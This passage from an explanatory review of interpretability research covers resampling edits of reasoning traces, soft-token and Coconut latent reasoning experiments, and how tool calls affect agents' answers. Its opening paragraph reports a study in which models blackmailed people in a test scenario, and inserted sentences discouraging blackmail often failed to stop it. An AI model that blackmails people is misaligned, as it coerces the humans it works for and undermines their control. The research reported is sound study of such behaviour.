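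The effect of an edit also depends on where the inserted text comes from. When the team inserted handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail, or sentences taken from other models, the outcome hardly changed. The models often continued as if these sentences were absent, or soon generated text that overrode them. Sentences with a similar meaning that the model itself had generated at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. A small effect from a handwritten edit is therefore poor evidence that a reasoning step is unimportant. Unfamiliar inputs cause a similar problem for integrated gradients.

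### Feeding back a mixture of tokens

Some methods avoid sampling during the reasoning. Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, gives the model a weighted average of all token vectors as its next input. If token $k$ has probability $p_k$ and vector $e_k$, the input is

$$\tilde e = \sum_k p_k\, e_k$$

Supporters hope this lets a model pursue several lines of reasoning at once. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) presents the method as an approximation to summing over every possible sequence of tokens. But a transformer is not linear, so the average may not match that sum, and tests are needed to show whether the alternatives survive.

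Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners*, tested three open models on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average scores:

| Model | Sampled tokens | Likeliest token at each step | Soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50% | 71.57% | 72.13% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35% | 82.64% | 80.06% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99% | 76.85% | 79.21% |

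Soft tokens did worse than sampling on all three. To find out why, the team examined nearly a million reasoning steps by QwQ-32B. After a soft token, the model's next prediction was almost the same as after the most likely token alone. Even when the researchers set the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, the less likely token was clearly detectable only in the early layers.

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, reached a similar conclusion and found that most soft tokens put nearly all their weight on one token. In QwQ-32B, the average entropy of the token weights was 0.18, about the same as for a split of 95% to 5%. To test more even mixtures, they gave Pythia-1B, another open model, equal mixtures of several tokens. The model's predictions were still uncertain in the middle layers but became nearly certain in the last ones. This shift did not occur in a network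 with random weights and developed gradually during training, so learning to predict single tokens probably causes it.

They also studied Coconut, which trains a model to feed its last internal vector back as the next input. The task was to follow a chain of invented facts, such as "every dax is a wug", and choose between two answers. The researchers then removed these internal steps:

| Model | Accuracy with internal steps | Accuracy without them |
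|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| SmolLM2-135M, fine-tuned | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, fine-tuned | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Two layers, trained from scratch | 94.5% | 13.8% |
| Twelve layers, trained from scratch | 91.2% | 34.1% |

The fine-tuned models had learned a shortcut that found the answer directly from the question. Only the small models trained from scratch, on a simplified version of the task, needed the internal steps. Their vectors also gave substantial probability to several possible next facts at once, which is the best evidence for parallel reasoning in these experiments. But the drop in accuracy to 13.8% when the steps were removed probably overstates how much these models needed them. If the simplified task also offers two answers, guessing would score 50%, which suggests that removing the steps disrupted the models in other ways too.

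Both teams mostly decode internal vectors into probabilities over tokens. This decoding could miss information that a model retains about alternatives, even when its next token is certain. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues also point out that a mixture of "(" and "{" is not a mixture of two strategies, so parallel reasoning may require mixing something larger than tokens.

Better scores would not settle whether soft tokens let a model reason in parallel. Wu and colleagues found that adding random noise with Gumbel-softmax made soft tokens more accurate than ordinary sampling. *SofT-GRPO*, which claims to outperform reinforcement learning with ordinary tokens, uses the same kind of noise. The benefit could therefore come from greater variety between attempts rather than parallel reasoning within one attempt.

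Later work further supports the sceptics. *Rationale Distribution Distillation via Flow Matching for Distributional Continuous Latent Reasoning* (2026) cites controlled experiments in which Coconut and a related method gained nothing from training on several valid solutions to each problem. *SuperThoughts* (2026) notes that such methods often do worse than written reasoning on difficult benchmarks. Its own more modest method compresses pairs of consecutive tokens into single vectors, so the mixture represents two successive steps rather than two competing ones.

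### Following an answer across a tool call

When a model calls a tool, it writes the tool's name and arguments as text. An external program then runs and returns a result, which is added to the model's input. The tool resembles an operator in Neural Programmer because its function does not depend on the network's weights. But the same web search can return different results at different times, and gradients can't pass through the program.

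The decision to make the call takes place inside the network, so researchers can still study it. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares prompts that ask a model to carry out a task with similar prompts that ask it only to analyse one. It measures how much each attention head adds directly to the score of the marker that opens a tool call. It also copies a head's output from the first kind of prompt into a run on the second and lets the rest of the model recompute. Two heads added little directly but had a substantial effect when their outputs were copied, because they act through later parts of the model. Ranking heads only by direct contribution would therefore understate their importance.

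A separate question is whether the tool helped. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) compares the answers of two agents that use tools to answer questions about images, DeepEyesV2 and Thyme, with those of systems that cannot use tools, on 15 benchmarks. Such comparisons need to be made question by question. If an agent is right on 70 questions with tools and 65 without, the tools may have corrected five answers and spoiled none, or corrected twenty and spoiled fifteen. An agent that learned to rely on tools may also do unusually badly without them, which would make the tools look more useful than they are.

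The same study uses another model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to judge whether each tool result added anything. The judge is told not to call a result useful just because the final answer was right, since many calls only repeat or reformat information the agent already had. These judgments give more detail than accuracy does, but they depend on how the judge reads the reasoning text, which may not show what influenced the answer.

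*ToolFailBench* (2026) compares the final answer with what the tool returned. Its judge counts matching values as faithful use and looks for invented values, as well as answers that contradict the tool but match facts the model probably memorised in training. These contradictions are particularly informative because a matching answer could also come from memory. If the tool returns 1946 but the model answers 1945, it did not use the result.

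*From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends recording the chosen tool, its arguments, its result and every later step that used the result. This record shows which information was available to the model, but not whether it changed the answer. To test that, a researcher can edit the returned text, for example by changing a count from 5 to 7, and let the model continue many times from that point. Tool results are convenient to test this way because they are short, readable text that anyone running the system can edit, whereas the weights of an attention head are spread across thousands of tokens.
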